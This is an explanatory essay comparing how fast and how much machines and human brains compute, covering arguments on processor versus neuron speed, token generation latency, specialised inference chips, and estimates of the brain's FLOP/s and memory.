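Bostrom gave a well-known version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage available as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He says neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles per second, ten million times faster. Axons carry spikes at up to 120 metres per second, while optical links carry signals at 300 million metres per second. If any two parts of a system had to exchange signals within 10 milliseconds, a brain could be no more than about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet.

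Bostrom argues that slow neurons force the brain to do most of its work in parallel, since nothing it does in under a second can take much more than a hundred steps in sequence. Many important algorithms are hard to run in parallel. A machine could combine the brain's kind of pattern recognition with long chains of fast steps, and might then do many tasks more efficiently. Bostrom's comparison is about serial speed. He doesn't conclude that a machine would think ten million times faster, and he thought that the brain still compared well with computers in total computing power.

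Yudkowsky and Soares make a more specific claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start from a billion transistor switches a second and a hundred spikes a second, and suppose that it takes 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike. A machine could then think faster than a person by a factor of

10⁹ / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

They later explained in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that the 1,000 is the number of steps in series, not the total number of operations. They imagine that hundreds of transistors record how strongly a neuron is firing and have to change state 1,000 times in a row as the spike travels, because each interaction along the way affects the next. They consider this a generous allowance. Extra work that could happen at the same time would take more transistors but no more time.

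The 1,000 steps cover only the information that a spike passes on, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors this computation would need, but they would be surprised if it took well over 1,000 steps in series. If it took another 1,000, the speed-up would fall to 5,000-fold.

Their claim is about what physics allows, and they also say that they aren't estimating what it takes to simulate a neuron in chemical detail. To illustrate the claim, they describe a device with fixed wiring that works out which neurons will fire next from those firing now. It would run at transistor speeds, but they admit that it couldn't learn and probably wouldn't be accurate enough to do what a brain does.

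### How long a token takes

In early 2024, Erdil had already objected to this kind of comparison in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He pointed out that one tick of a chip's clock is far too short for an AI system to complete any useful step.

His example is Nvidia's A100, which runs at up to 1.41 billion ticks per second. The chip needs about 30 ticks to read from its fastest cache (a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits) and 200 to 350 to read from the next one. Because of delays like these, the A100 takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, to multiply even the smallest matrices (tables of numbers). A multiplication large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.

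A model has to do many of these multiplications one after another, because each layer works on the output of the one before. Erdil assumes 100 layers with two multiplications each. At 100 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds and produce one token. The model can't start the next token until that one is finished, so it can write only 50 tokens per second. Serving many users at once raises the chip's throughput but doesn't generate any one sequence faster.

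Erdil concluded that the AI systems of the time didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and that throughput is usually the better comparison. His calculation is a good argument against treating the factor of ten million as a difference in speed of thought. But by his numbers, the machine still has an advantage in serial speed. The chip finishes 10,000 matrix multiplications in sequence every second, about a hundred times as many steps as Bostrom thinks the brain can perform. That comparison is rough, because a matrix multiplication and a step in the brain may do very different amounts of useful work.

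The 20-millisecond figure also depends on using each chip efficiently. Steinhardt (2022), in *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, calculated that if developers split every multiplication among hundreds of GPUs, giving each GPU only a small block, each multiplication would take 4 to 5 microseconds. A model that needs 160 of them in sequence could then produce a token in about 0.7 milliseconds, while people take around 250 milliseconds to read a word.

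Steinhardt also calculated that if developers let GPU utilisation fall by a factor of k, the model runs k² times as fast, so they could quadruple its speed by paying twice as much per token. This works only until the delay in sending messages between GPUs becomes important.

That delay is a large part of why companies don't offer much faster models, according to Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*. In a simple version of his model, the time to produce one token is

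T = 8hL(√N − 1) + M/(N × B)

L is the number of layers, h is the time a message takes to pass between two GPUs (about a microsecond), and N is the number of GPUs. M is the size of the model in bytes, and B is each GPU's memory bandwidth. The first term is the time the GPUs spend combining their results, and the second is the time they spend reading the parameters. Adding GPUs reduces the reading time but increases the communication time, so beyond a certain number, more GPUs make the model slower.

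Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of parameters. A single H100 would take about 42 milliseconds to read all the parameters if they fit in its memory. With 26 H100s, reading takes 1.6 milliseconds and communication takes 2.6, which allows 234 tokens per second, the most possible with any number of H100s. The maximum is 966 tokens per second for the much smaller Llama 3 8B and 56 for GPT-4, based on an outside account of GPT-4's design.

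A large language model's speed rises with only the cube root of memory bandwidth, so memory eight times as fast would make the model about twice as fast. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* reports that this can also double a large model's speed, without raising its cost.

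### Generation speeds in 2026

Standard services still run at not far from 50 tokens per second. OpenAI offers selected customers an "Ultrafast" mode of its GPT-5.6 Sol model that writes up to 750 tokens per second. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) compares this with standard processing, and the 14-fold ratio puts the standard speed at about 54. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, says that Ultrafast is 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which would make Fable 5's speed about 68. GPUs may be able to run faster than these standard speeds, which are only the ones companies choose to sell.

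Ultrafast runs on hardware from Cerebras, which makes each processor from almost a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that other companies cut into many chips. Its newest processor has an area of 46,225 square millimetres, more than 50 times that of an H100 (Cerebras, 2026). It has 44 gigabytes of memory on the silicon, which it can read about 13,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its main memory. Work that would require dozens of GPUs to exchange data can stay on one processor.

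Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has gone further and built a model's parameters into the circuits of a chip. It claims more than 17,000 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B, or about 59 microseconds per token, which is less time than Erdil allowed for a single matrix multiplication. About a year and a half earlier, the programmer Simon Willison measured 1,833 tokens per second for the same model on Cerebras hardware (Willison 2024, *Cerebras Inference*). The comparison somewhat favors Taalas because its chip stores the parameters as 3-bit and 6-bit numbers (Willison 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*), and rounding them so heavily can make a model's answers worse.

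Taalas also claims 12,000 tokens per second for the far larger DeepSeek R1 on 30 chips, according to Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon*.

| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second for one user | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, 2024 | A typical large model | 50 | Erdil's calculation |
| 26 H100s | Llama 3 70B | 234 | Maximum in Erdil's 2025 model |
| 11 H100s | Llama 3 8B | 966 | Maximum in Erdil's 2025 model |
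| Cerebras, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,833 | Willison's test |
| Taalas, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 | Company's figure |
| Standard service, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54 | Ratio in Help Net Security |
| Cerebras, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 750 | Companies' figure |
| Cerebras CS-4, 2026 | GPT-OSS-120B | over 4,400 | Company's figure |

One reply under Erdil's post equates 50 tokens with about 20 words and assumes that a fast typist writes one word per second. On those assumptions, GPT-5.6 Sol at full speed writes 300 times as fast as a person. This doesn't show that the model thinks 300 times as fast, because people think faster than they type, and a reasoning model may write thousands of words to reach an answer that a person reaches after a moment's thought.

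Erdil also observed that better models tend to be slower per token. GPT-4 wrote more slowly than GPT-3.5, but he thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any difficult task. Comparing how long people and machines take to finish the same work makes more sense. One commenter's impression, which was not based on measurement, was that language models are 10 to 100 times faster on tasks that both can do. That estimate can't be extended with much confidence to tasks that only people can do.

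### Building the program into the chip

An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil that the brain has a separate physical part for each connection, while a GPU reuses a limited set of arithmetic circuits. Designers could copy the brain by giving every parameter of a model its own circuit. The engineer calculated that an H100 has about 564,000 circuits that can multiply two numbers and add the result to a total, so a model with 175 billion parameters would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. The engineer thought such a model could run about a million times faster than a brain.

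A reply questioned whether this would work for a larger system. A machine with 10¹⁵ such circuits, perhaps enough for a human-level system, would cover about two square kilometres. Light needs more than three microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a single clock could tick no more than about 300,000 times per second. The engineer had put the brain's rate at about 1,000 steps per second, so the machine's speed advantage would shrink from a million times to about 300 times.

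The engineer answered that the machine would have thousands of chips, each with its own clock, connected by optical links and working like an assembly line. An assembly line increases throughput, but each token still has to pass through every stage, so the distance between chips adds to the time each token takes.

Taalas has since hardwired Llama 3.1 8B into a chip about the size of one H100. By the engineer's method, the model's 8 billion parameters would need as much silicon as 14,000 H100s. The chip has 53 billion transistors, or fewer than seven per parameter. An ordinary 16-bit multiplier takes thousands of transistors, so the chip must share its arithmetic circuits or use much simpler ones. The gain is also much smaller than the engineer estimated, at about 18 times the GPU maximum for a model of that size.

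A hardwired chip can't run a different model, and its owner can't update the parameters. Companies that replace their models every few months may not want to buy new chips each time. Fixed parameters would be a more serious problem for a human-level system that had to keep learning as people do. Yudkowsky and Soares admit the same limitation in their imaginary device.

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the essayist Gwern thinks that current systems are still far from the physical limits. He starts with a Cerebras system that took 1.5 seconds to complete a programming task. He suggests that developers could shorten the model's reasoning, hardwire its parameters, design a more compact programming language and run the chips much faster while immersed in coolant. He wouldn't be surprised if these changes together cut the time to about 10 milliseconds. He doesn't calculate the gain from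 each change, and some would probably make the model less capable, so his proposal is better read as a list of possibilities than as a forecast.

### The dispute over 1,000 operations

Readers argued about Yudkowsky and Soares's figure in comments on posts by Max Harms, an AI safety researcher. The passage had angered some critics. One called it an egregious error because a spike represents far more computation than 1,000 transistor operations, and another wouldn't rule out billions of operations per spike. A neuron receives signals through roughly 1,000 synapses, and even if each synapse accounts for only one FLOP, each FLOP takes a great many transistor operations.

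Defenders replied that the book's argument depends only on the operations that must happen in sequence, while these critics were counting all of them. A processor takes about eight ticks to multiply two numbers. Simulating a spike could therefore involve more than a hundred multiplications, each depending on the last, and still fit into 1,000 ticks. If a neuron is more complicated than that, but the extra work can happen in parallel, the machine would need more circuits and could run at the same speed.

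The defenders are right about the arithmetic, and the later clarification supports their reading. But the book also says the speed-up would be possible on modern hardware, and this is true only of the transistors. One critic illustrated this with 7,000 fully interconnected neurons. He estimated that an H100 would take about a millisecond, or a million ticks, to compute one round of spikes.

His estimate is too high because he multiplied two tables of 7,000 by 7,000 numbers. One round of spikes only requires multiplying one such table by a single column of 7,000 numbers, which takes 7,000 times less arithmetic. The H100 would spend most of its time reading the table from memory, which would take about 30 microseconds, or 50,000 ticks. That would be about 300 times faster than neurons that spike a hundred times a second, but well short of 10,000 times faster, and a group of 7,000 neurons is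 a tiny fraction of a brain.

Another reader worried that moving information around might take longer than computing with it. At 10,000 times human speed, the machine would have one microsecond for each spike instead of 10 milliseconds. An electrical signal travelling at half the speed of light covers 150 metres in a microsecond, so signal speed would not be the obstacle. But a single message between two GPUs already takes about a microsecond, so the machine would need much faster connections than today's GPU clusters have, although its transistors wouldn't have to be any faster.

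One critic withdrew his objection after reading an argument about power. A brain gives off about 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre, while a desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, counting only a layer a millimetre thick. Engineers can put far more power into the same space than biology can, and they have usually used some of it to make circuits faster. This makes a large speed-up more plausible, but its size would depend on how efficiently the machine used the extra power.

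### Speed, parallelism and energy

Jacob Cannell, one of Byrnes's critics, argues that the brain is slow because slowness saves energy, and that it is already close to the physical limits of efficiency for a machine of its size and speed. Much of his argument concerns the energy needed to send signals. He estimates that a wire uses at least 10⁻¹⁹ joules to carry one bit reliably over one nanometre. The brain has about 10¹⁸ nanometres of wiring, or a million kilometres, and he assumes that each wire carries about ten bits per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives one watt. He estimates that computation in the synapses needs at least another 0.1 to 1 watt. He takes the brain's actual consumption as about 10 watts, so by his estimates it wastes at most about nine tenths of its energy.

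If each operation already uses nearly the minimum energy, a faster brain has to use more power. By Cannell's figures, a machine as efficient as the brain would use 10 watts at 1,000 steps per second, 10 kilowatts at a million, and 10 megawatts at a billion. At the highest speed, a brain-sized machine would be hotter than the surface of the sun. With only 10 watts, a designer could have a large, slow memory or a small, fast one. Cannell thinks the large memory is more useful, because an intelligent system has to store what it has learned.

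Chip designers chose speed, and a modern GPU does enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at brain speed, but Cannell estimates that it has less than a thousandth of the memory it would need. Storing the network takes about 1,000 GPUs. Each GPU has to read its part of the network from memory at every step, so it is more efficient to use each read for many minds at once. The 1,000 GPUs can then run 1,000 copies at about human speed, but not one copy at 1,000 times that speed. Companies that serve language models make the same tradeoff when they process many users' requests together. Cannell concludes that even a superintelligence on ordinary hardware couldn't think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock speed.

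Readers objected mainly that energy doesn't limit machines as it limits animals. Birds fly further per calorie than planes do, but planes burn jet fuel and cross the Atlantic much faster. Cannell's numbers support this objection. A machine as efficient as the brain would use 10 kilowatts, about as much as 14 H100s, to think 1,000 times as fast as a person. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost a dollar an hour. Nobody can build such a machine yet, and with GPUs, communication delays would stop the speed-up long before the electricity became too expensive. Cannell explains well why brains are slow and why GPUs are better at running many copies of an AI than one fast copy, but he hasn't shown that a machine with more power and better connections would have to be slow too.

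Cannell's estimate for wires is also open to doubt. One reader pointed out that an ordinary copper network cable carries 10 billion bits per second over 100 metres with 2 to 5 watts at each end, but Cannell's formula implies it should need about 100 watts. The formula fits measurements of the tiny wires on chips, so it may describe current chip-making fairly well without being a law of physics.

Even if the brain wastes almost no energy, it might still use an algorithm that a faster machine could improve on. One reader gave the example of calculating a sine. A program that has to answer within two clock ticks must look the answer up in an enormous table, but with 200 ticks it can calculate the answer using hardly any memory. Because neurons are slow, the brain may rely on something like the table. If so, a machine with fast parts could do the same work with much less memory and a longer chain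 of steps. This is Bostrom's point about sequential algorithms, and it is a reason to think that hardware unlike the brain might be enough, though nobody has found such an algorithm that produces human-level intelligence.

### What a faster machine could do

A human-level program might well run faster than a person. Language models already write much faster than people, and specialised chips speed them up by another factor of ten or more. How much faster the program ran would depend on how many steps it had to take in sequence and how much its owner would pay for speed. The first version could even be slower than a person. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary PCs played at a rating of only 2,400 to 2,500 and would have needed far more time per move to match Kasparov, even though the PCs' processors went through hundreds of thousands of clock cycles for every spike of a fast neuron.

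Faster thinking would also speed up some work much more than other work. A commenter on Erdil's post imagined an AI designing engines that thinks a million times faster than people. Each round takes a month to manufacture the prototypes and a month to test them. If the AI needs ten rounds, it finishes the project in 20 months. People would have taken a century, so the AI is only 60 times faster. Another commenter replied that such a fast thinker could write better simulations and choose its experiments more carefully, so it might need fewer rounds. It is uncertain how far simulation could replace physical tests, and the answer would differ between designing an engine and proving a theorem.

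Switching speed is not evidence that anyone can find the program for human-level AI. Intel's 4004 ran at 740 kilohertz in 1971, 3,700 times faster than a neuron by Bostrom's comparison, but it was far too small to run a human mind. Switching speed also doesn't help predict when human-level AI will arrive. Clock speeds have risen very little since the mid-2000s, when computers could barely hold a conversation, so the ratio of processor speed to neuron speed has hardly changed since then.

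## How much computation a brain performs and what machines do with as much

A brain has no arithmetic circuits to count, so researchers estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the brain's work. Their estimates run from about 10¹² to 10²¹ FLOP/s. Nvidia rates one H100 chip at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so matching a brain's computation could take anywhere from a thousandth of a chip to a million chips.

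Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his 2020 report, which compares four ways to estimate how much computation the brain performs: modelling the brain's mechanisms, finding machines that do the same job as one part of the brain, working out what the brain's energy supply allows, and measuring how much information the brain moves around. He gives most weight to the first.

### Counting spikes

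Simulating a brain in extreme detail would take an enormous amount of computation, so estimates of how much is needed depend on what a model can leave out. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell affects how well the brain does a task only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduced those signals could skip the rest of the cell's chemistry.

He multiplies the number of synapses by how often spikes reach them and by the arithmetic needed to reproduce each spike's effect:

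(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

In the simplest models, a spike adds the strength of the synapse to a running total in the receiving neuron, which takes about one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. The program also has to work out when each neuron fires. The same range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, divided among 10¹¹ neurons, gives each one 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for this. The upper figure is enough to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the currents through a neuron's membrane with a set of equations. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail unnecessary.

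Learning adds to the total, because synapses change strength and new ones grow. Carlsmith is unsure how much arithmetic this takes, but many of the changes are slow, so a program wouldn't have to update them often. He thinks the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells and local electric fields, may also take little computation to simulate, even if they matter a great deal to how the brain works, because they tend to be slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. If each of 10¹⁵ synapses contained a chemical process that a program had to update every 100 seconds, at 100 FLOP per update, the simulation would need another 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is well within his range.

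Counting spikes could also give too low or too high a figure. If timing in the brain is so precise that a program has to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second. But a program might need less computation than the spike count suggests. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so the program might not have to model them one by one. Evolution also had to build the brain from slow cells and could never redesign it from scratch. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing, although he notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

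### Dendrites and proteins

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, objected in 2015 to estimates, such as Kurzweil's, that count only spikes and synapses. A neuron receives most of its signals through dendrites, branching fibres that can produce small spikes of their own. Dettmers therefore treats each neuron as a small convolutional network, like those used in computer vision.

Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. Dettmers assumes a filter with 60 entries for its numerous granule cells (three branches on each of four dendrites, over five time steps) and one with 50,000 entries for the much larger Purkinje cells. He estimates that the whole brain performs about 10²¹ FLOP/s, nearly two million times the practical speed of the fastest computer of 2013. He calls this a lower bound because it leaves out the proteins that carry signals inside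 a neuron and the genes that a neuron switches on and off as it works.

The estimate depends heavily on the cerebellum. Dettmers thinks the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation, although he assigns almost all of the brain's important functions to the cortex. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that the cerebellum is mainly a workaround for how slowly signals travel through neurons. If he is right, an electronic machine could do without most of it. Dettmers also says that most neurons fire 50 to 1,000 times per second, while Carlsmith thinks the average rate is at most about once per second.

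The objection about proteins and genes is weaker than it first appears. Dettmers himself describes this machinery as responding to demands that last minutes to hours, and a simulation would need to update such slow processes only infrequently. It also wouldn't need a separate calculation for each of a cell's ten billion proteins if only their combined effect on the cell's signals matters.

More recent neuroscience supports him about dendrites, but not necessarily about how much computation it takes to simulate them. The review *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* concludes that dendrites do much of a neuron's processing before the signals reach the cell body. Its example is "exclusive or", a logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The earliest artificial neural networks couldn't calculate it with a single layer, but a computer can do it with a handful of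 logic operations, far fewer than one FLOP requires. Byrnes draws a similar conclusion from a paper on dendrites in the cortex, which he summarises as "basically just some ANDs and ORs".

A better argument for a high figure comes from attempts to imitate whole neurons. Carlsmith mentions that a neural network built by Beniaguev and colleagues in 2020 to predict one neuron's behaviour could imply 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain, or 10¹⁰ per neuron. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that human neurons, which have larger dendritic trees and respond more steeply to some inputs, are harder to imitate than rat neurons. Networks with 128 units in each layer predicted a human neuron less accurately than a rat neuron at every depth the researchers tried.

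This is good evidence that human neurons do something complicated, but weaker evidence about how much computation a human-level program would need. The networks had to reproduce the output of detailed simulations, including small changes in voltage that produce no spike, and much of that detail may not matter to what a person can do. The result also depends on how well this kind of network suits the problem, because a network could need billions of FLOP to imitate something that a few well-chosen equations would reproduce.

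A brain could also need fewer neurons if each one is complicated. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* compares simple and dendritic artificial neurons that use equal amounts of computation. A layer of eight simple neurons with eight inputs takes 8 × 8, or 64, multiplications. A layer of four dendritic neurons with four inputs, with each input repeated on four dendrites, takes 4 × 4 × 4, also 64, but has half as many outputs to send on. If dendrites exist partly to save wiring, a count of neurons understates the brain's computation, but the correction may be much smaller than a factor of a million.

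### Scaling up from the eye

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the few parts of the brain whose job computers can partly do. Moravec estimated its computation at a billion calculations per second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. It also does things he left out, such as anticipating where a moving object will go and signalling when something expected doesn't appear. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that neural networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

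The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, mass, volume or energy use. Multiplying the estimates of the retina's computation by these ratios gives a range of 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Both ends are very uncertain, because Moravec's program did less than a retina does and the neural networks may use more computation than necessary.

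Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation from the visual cortex, using an image classifier called EfficientNet-B2. The classifier uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures per second, so matching a person's speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, he assumes that recognising pictures takes up 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, and that a program would need 100 times as much computation to match the reliability of human vision. These assumptions give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, and others give 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

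He calls these assumptions "very made-up", and they could easily be wrong by a large factor. But they make very high estimates a little less plausible. To get well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, one would have to assume that the classifier does about a thousandth of the work of 1% of the primary visual cortex, which is a small part of the brain.

### Energy and communication

Physics limits how much a brain can compute with its energy supply of about 20 watts. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. A computer that erased only one bit per FLOP could do at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on the brain's energy. With 8-bit numbers the limit is about 10²¹, and with the multiplication circuits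 in current chips it is about 10¹⁹.

The brain may not work like such a computer. It doesn't have to do arithmetic the way chips do, and in theory a machine can carry out long calculations while erasing almost no information. Carlsmith therefore doesn't treat these figures as strict limits, though he thinks it unlikely that matching the brain would take more computation.

Byrnes disagrees with a Metaculus forecaster who argued that evolution should have brought neurons within a factor of about a hundred of the Landauer limit. An axon uses energy to carry a spike, but moving a bit doesn't erase it, so that energy isn't used for computation in Landauer's sense. A spike in the cortex uses 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times kT, and Byrnes doesn't believe that each one does work that would unavoidably take millions of FLOP. Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s looks doubtful for the same reason. If it is a lower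 bound, the brain would have to be at least nearly as efficient as an ideal 8-bit computer.

Communication is easier to estimate than computation, because spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance messages. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* explains the figure Grace used in her forecast, 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS). This range comes from multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. A computer's TEPS score comes from a test in which it searches a large random network by following every connection.

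The comparison assumes that a spike carries about as much information as the computer's message and that the shape of the network makes little difference. The networks in the test have about 32 connections per node, while a neuron has several thousand. But the brain's connections may be more local, which would make them easier for a computer to handle. When AI Impacts made the estimate, matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour.

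To convert the result to FLOP/s, AI Impacts used the ratio in eight top supercomputers, which did about 500 to 600 FLOP for each edge they traversed. That puts the brain at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But engineers designed those machines to do a lot of arithmetic because their customers wanted it, and the brain's ratio could be very different.

AI Impacts regards its communication estimate as relatively independent of estimates of the brain's computation. That is true of Moravec's estimate, which started from the retina. But Carlsmith, like AI Impacts, begins by multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rate, so the agreement between the two is much weaker evidence that they are right. If either input is wrong, both estimates are wrong by the same factor.

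| How researchers made the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Counting spikes at synapses | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Scaling up neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Scaling up an image classifier | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Converting communication with supercomputers' ratio | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Treating each neuron as a convolutional network | 10²¹ |
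| Landauer limit for ordinary arithmetic at 20 watts | at most 10¹⁹–7 × 10²¹ |

Based on these estimates, Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough, and he puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%. These are the personal judgements of a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts he spoke to weren't a representative sample and may have leaned towards low figures. The later work on dendrites is a reason to take the upper part of his range more seriously, but it doesn't give a better central estimate.

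### One chip and one brain

One H100 does about as much arithmetic as a brain by Carlsmith's central estimate, but it uses 700 watts instead of 20, which makes the brain 35 times as energy-efficient. If matching the brain takes only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the chip is nearly three times as efficient as the brain, and if it takes 10¹⁷, the brain is 3,500 times as efficient as the chip. The common claim that brains compute far more efficiently than chips therefore depends on which estimate is right. The difference matters little for running one program, because 700 watts costs about 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

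Memory is a bigger difficulty. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 1,250 H100s, close to Cannell's estimate of 1,000 GPUs. If a person's knowledge fits into 100 gigabytes, as Byrnes now thinks, two H100s would be enough to store it.

Byrnes's figure covers the memory needed to store what a person has learned, but the learning itself may need much more. Byrnes later conceded that he had confused the two. He suggests that the brain tracks a huge number of guesses about the world, most of them false, in case evidence builds up for one of them. Similarly, machine-learning researchers have found that training a large network and then compressing it works better than training a small one from the start. A program that has finished learning might therefore fit on a couple of chips even if one that keeps learning as a person does would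 not.

The brain also stores information and calculates with it in the same place. A synapse's strength is part of the connection, so the brain doesn't have to fetch it from a separate memory. An H100 can do about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. If a program had to read one byte for every spike that arrives at a synapse, it would read 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bytes per second, which would take 3 to 300 H100s. A single chip that can do as much arithmetic as a brain could therefore still be too slow because of the time it spends reading memory.

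Paul Christiano has made a loose comparison that points the other way. He thinks the brain's capacity to move information looks no better than that of the V100, a much older chip. Carlsmith reports this but hasn't checked it. The two calculations probably differ because they count different things. A program that kept related information together, or ignored whatever wasn't relevant at the moment, would read far less than one that looked up every synapse. Byrnes thinks people leave most of their memories dormant in this way, which is why someone may need several hints to recall an old drawing.

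Most of these differences don't matter to anyone with a large cluster. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, more than the top of Carlsmith's range. A developer that does 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in four months needs machines that average 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which equals 50,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Such a cluster also has enough memory for many brains, even at a byte per synapse. Only under an estimate like Dettmers's would it be too slow to match one brain. By his figure, a brain would need a million H100s, which would use 700 megawatts.

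### What machines do with less computation than a brain

Most AI systems use far less computation than a human brain when they run, and some still beat people. Christiano observed in 2018 that playing chess better than any human takes a much smaller "brain" than an insect's. Byrnes checked this and thought it plausible. A neural network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play superhuman chess, while a honey bee has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses. Christiano added that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He thought a mind no bigger than a crow's could conceivably outdo people at science if it were designed for the purpose.

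Language models are a more useful comparison because they do a wider range of work. Byrnes supposes that a tenth of the cortex handles language and abstract ideas of the sort GPT-3 handles, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. If the cortex does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, one such thought takes about 3 × 10¹² FLOP. He estimates that one step of GPT-3, including the computation needed to learn from it, takes a tenth of that. This makes it hard to argue that language models fall short of people because they have too little computation when they run. But the comparison is too rough to show that GPT-3 was more efficient than the brain, because each step produces only one token, which may be much less than a thought.

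*My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes how much a small model could gain from better software around it. Dettmers began with a model of 8 billion parameters that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made from bug reports in real software projects. He read its attempts and found that it kept misspelling the names of functions it was trying to look up. A program that searched for the closest match raised its score to 7%. Fixing commands it left unfinished raised the score to 14%, and similar repairs raised it to 24%, about the same as the score of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at the time.

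An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion FLOP per token, so at 50 tokens per second it uses 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. That is less than a tenth of the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range. The model could already do much of the work, but careless errors hid this. However, fixing only a quarter of the bugs would not be good enough for a working programmer, and correcting careless errors can't give the model an ability it never learned.

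### What the best systems can do

Larger models have since improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares progress on four measures: its own index of many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, and the time horizon published by METR, which evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

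Progress sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best explanation for the data was a change around 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models. These models started from a higher level than earlier ones and then improved two to three times as fast. Part of the gain came from letting models do more computation before they answer, so better software wasn't the only cause.

Epoch AI cautions that the three measures showing faster progress mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, which lets developers train models by trial and error. Progress on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, has continued at its old pace. Few older results were also available for comparison, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

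METR's measure is also reaching its upper limit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and real jobs often have vaguer goals than a test, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can replace someone for two working days.

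Dettmers's account illustrates how uneven the abilities of AI agents are. He thinks agents should write more than 90% of code and text, and he says a model produced over 95% of some of his essays, mostly from his dictation. But when he built an agent to handle his email and timed himself, he found Gmail quicker, because reading and correcting the drafts took up the time the agent saved.

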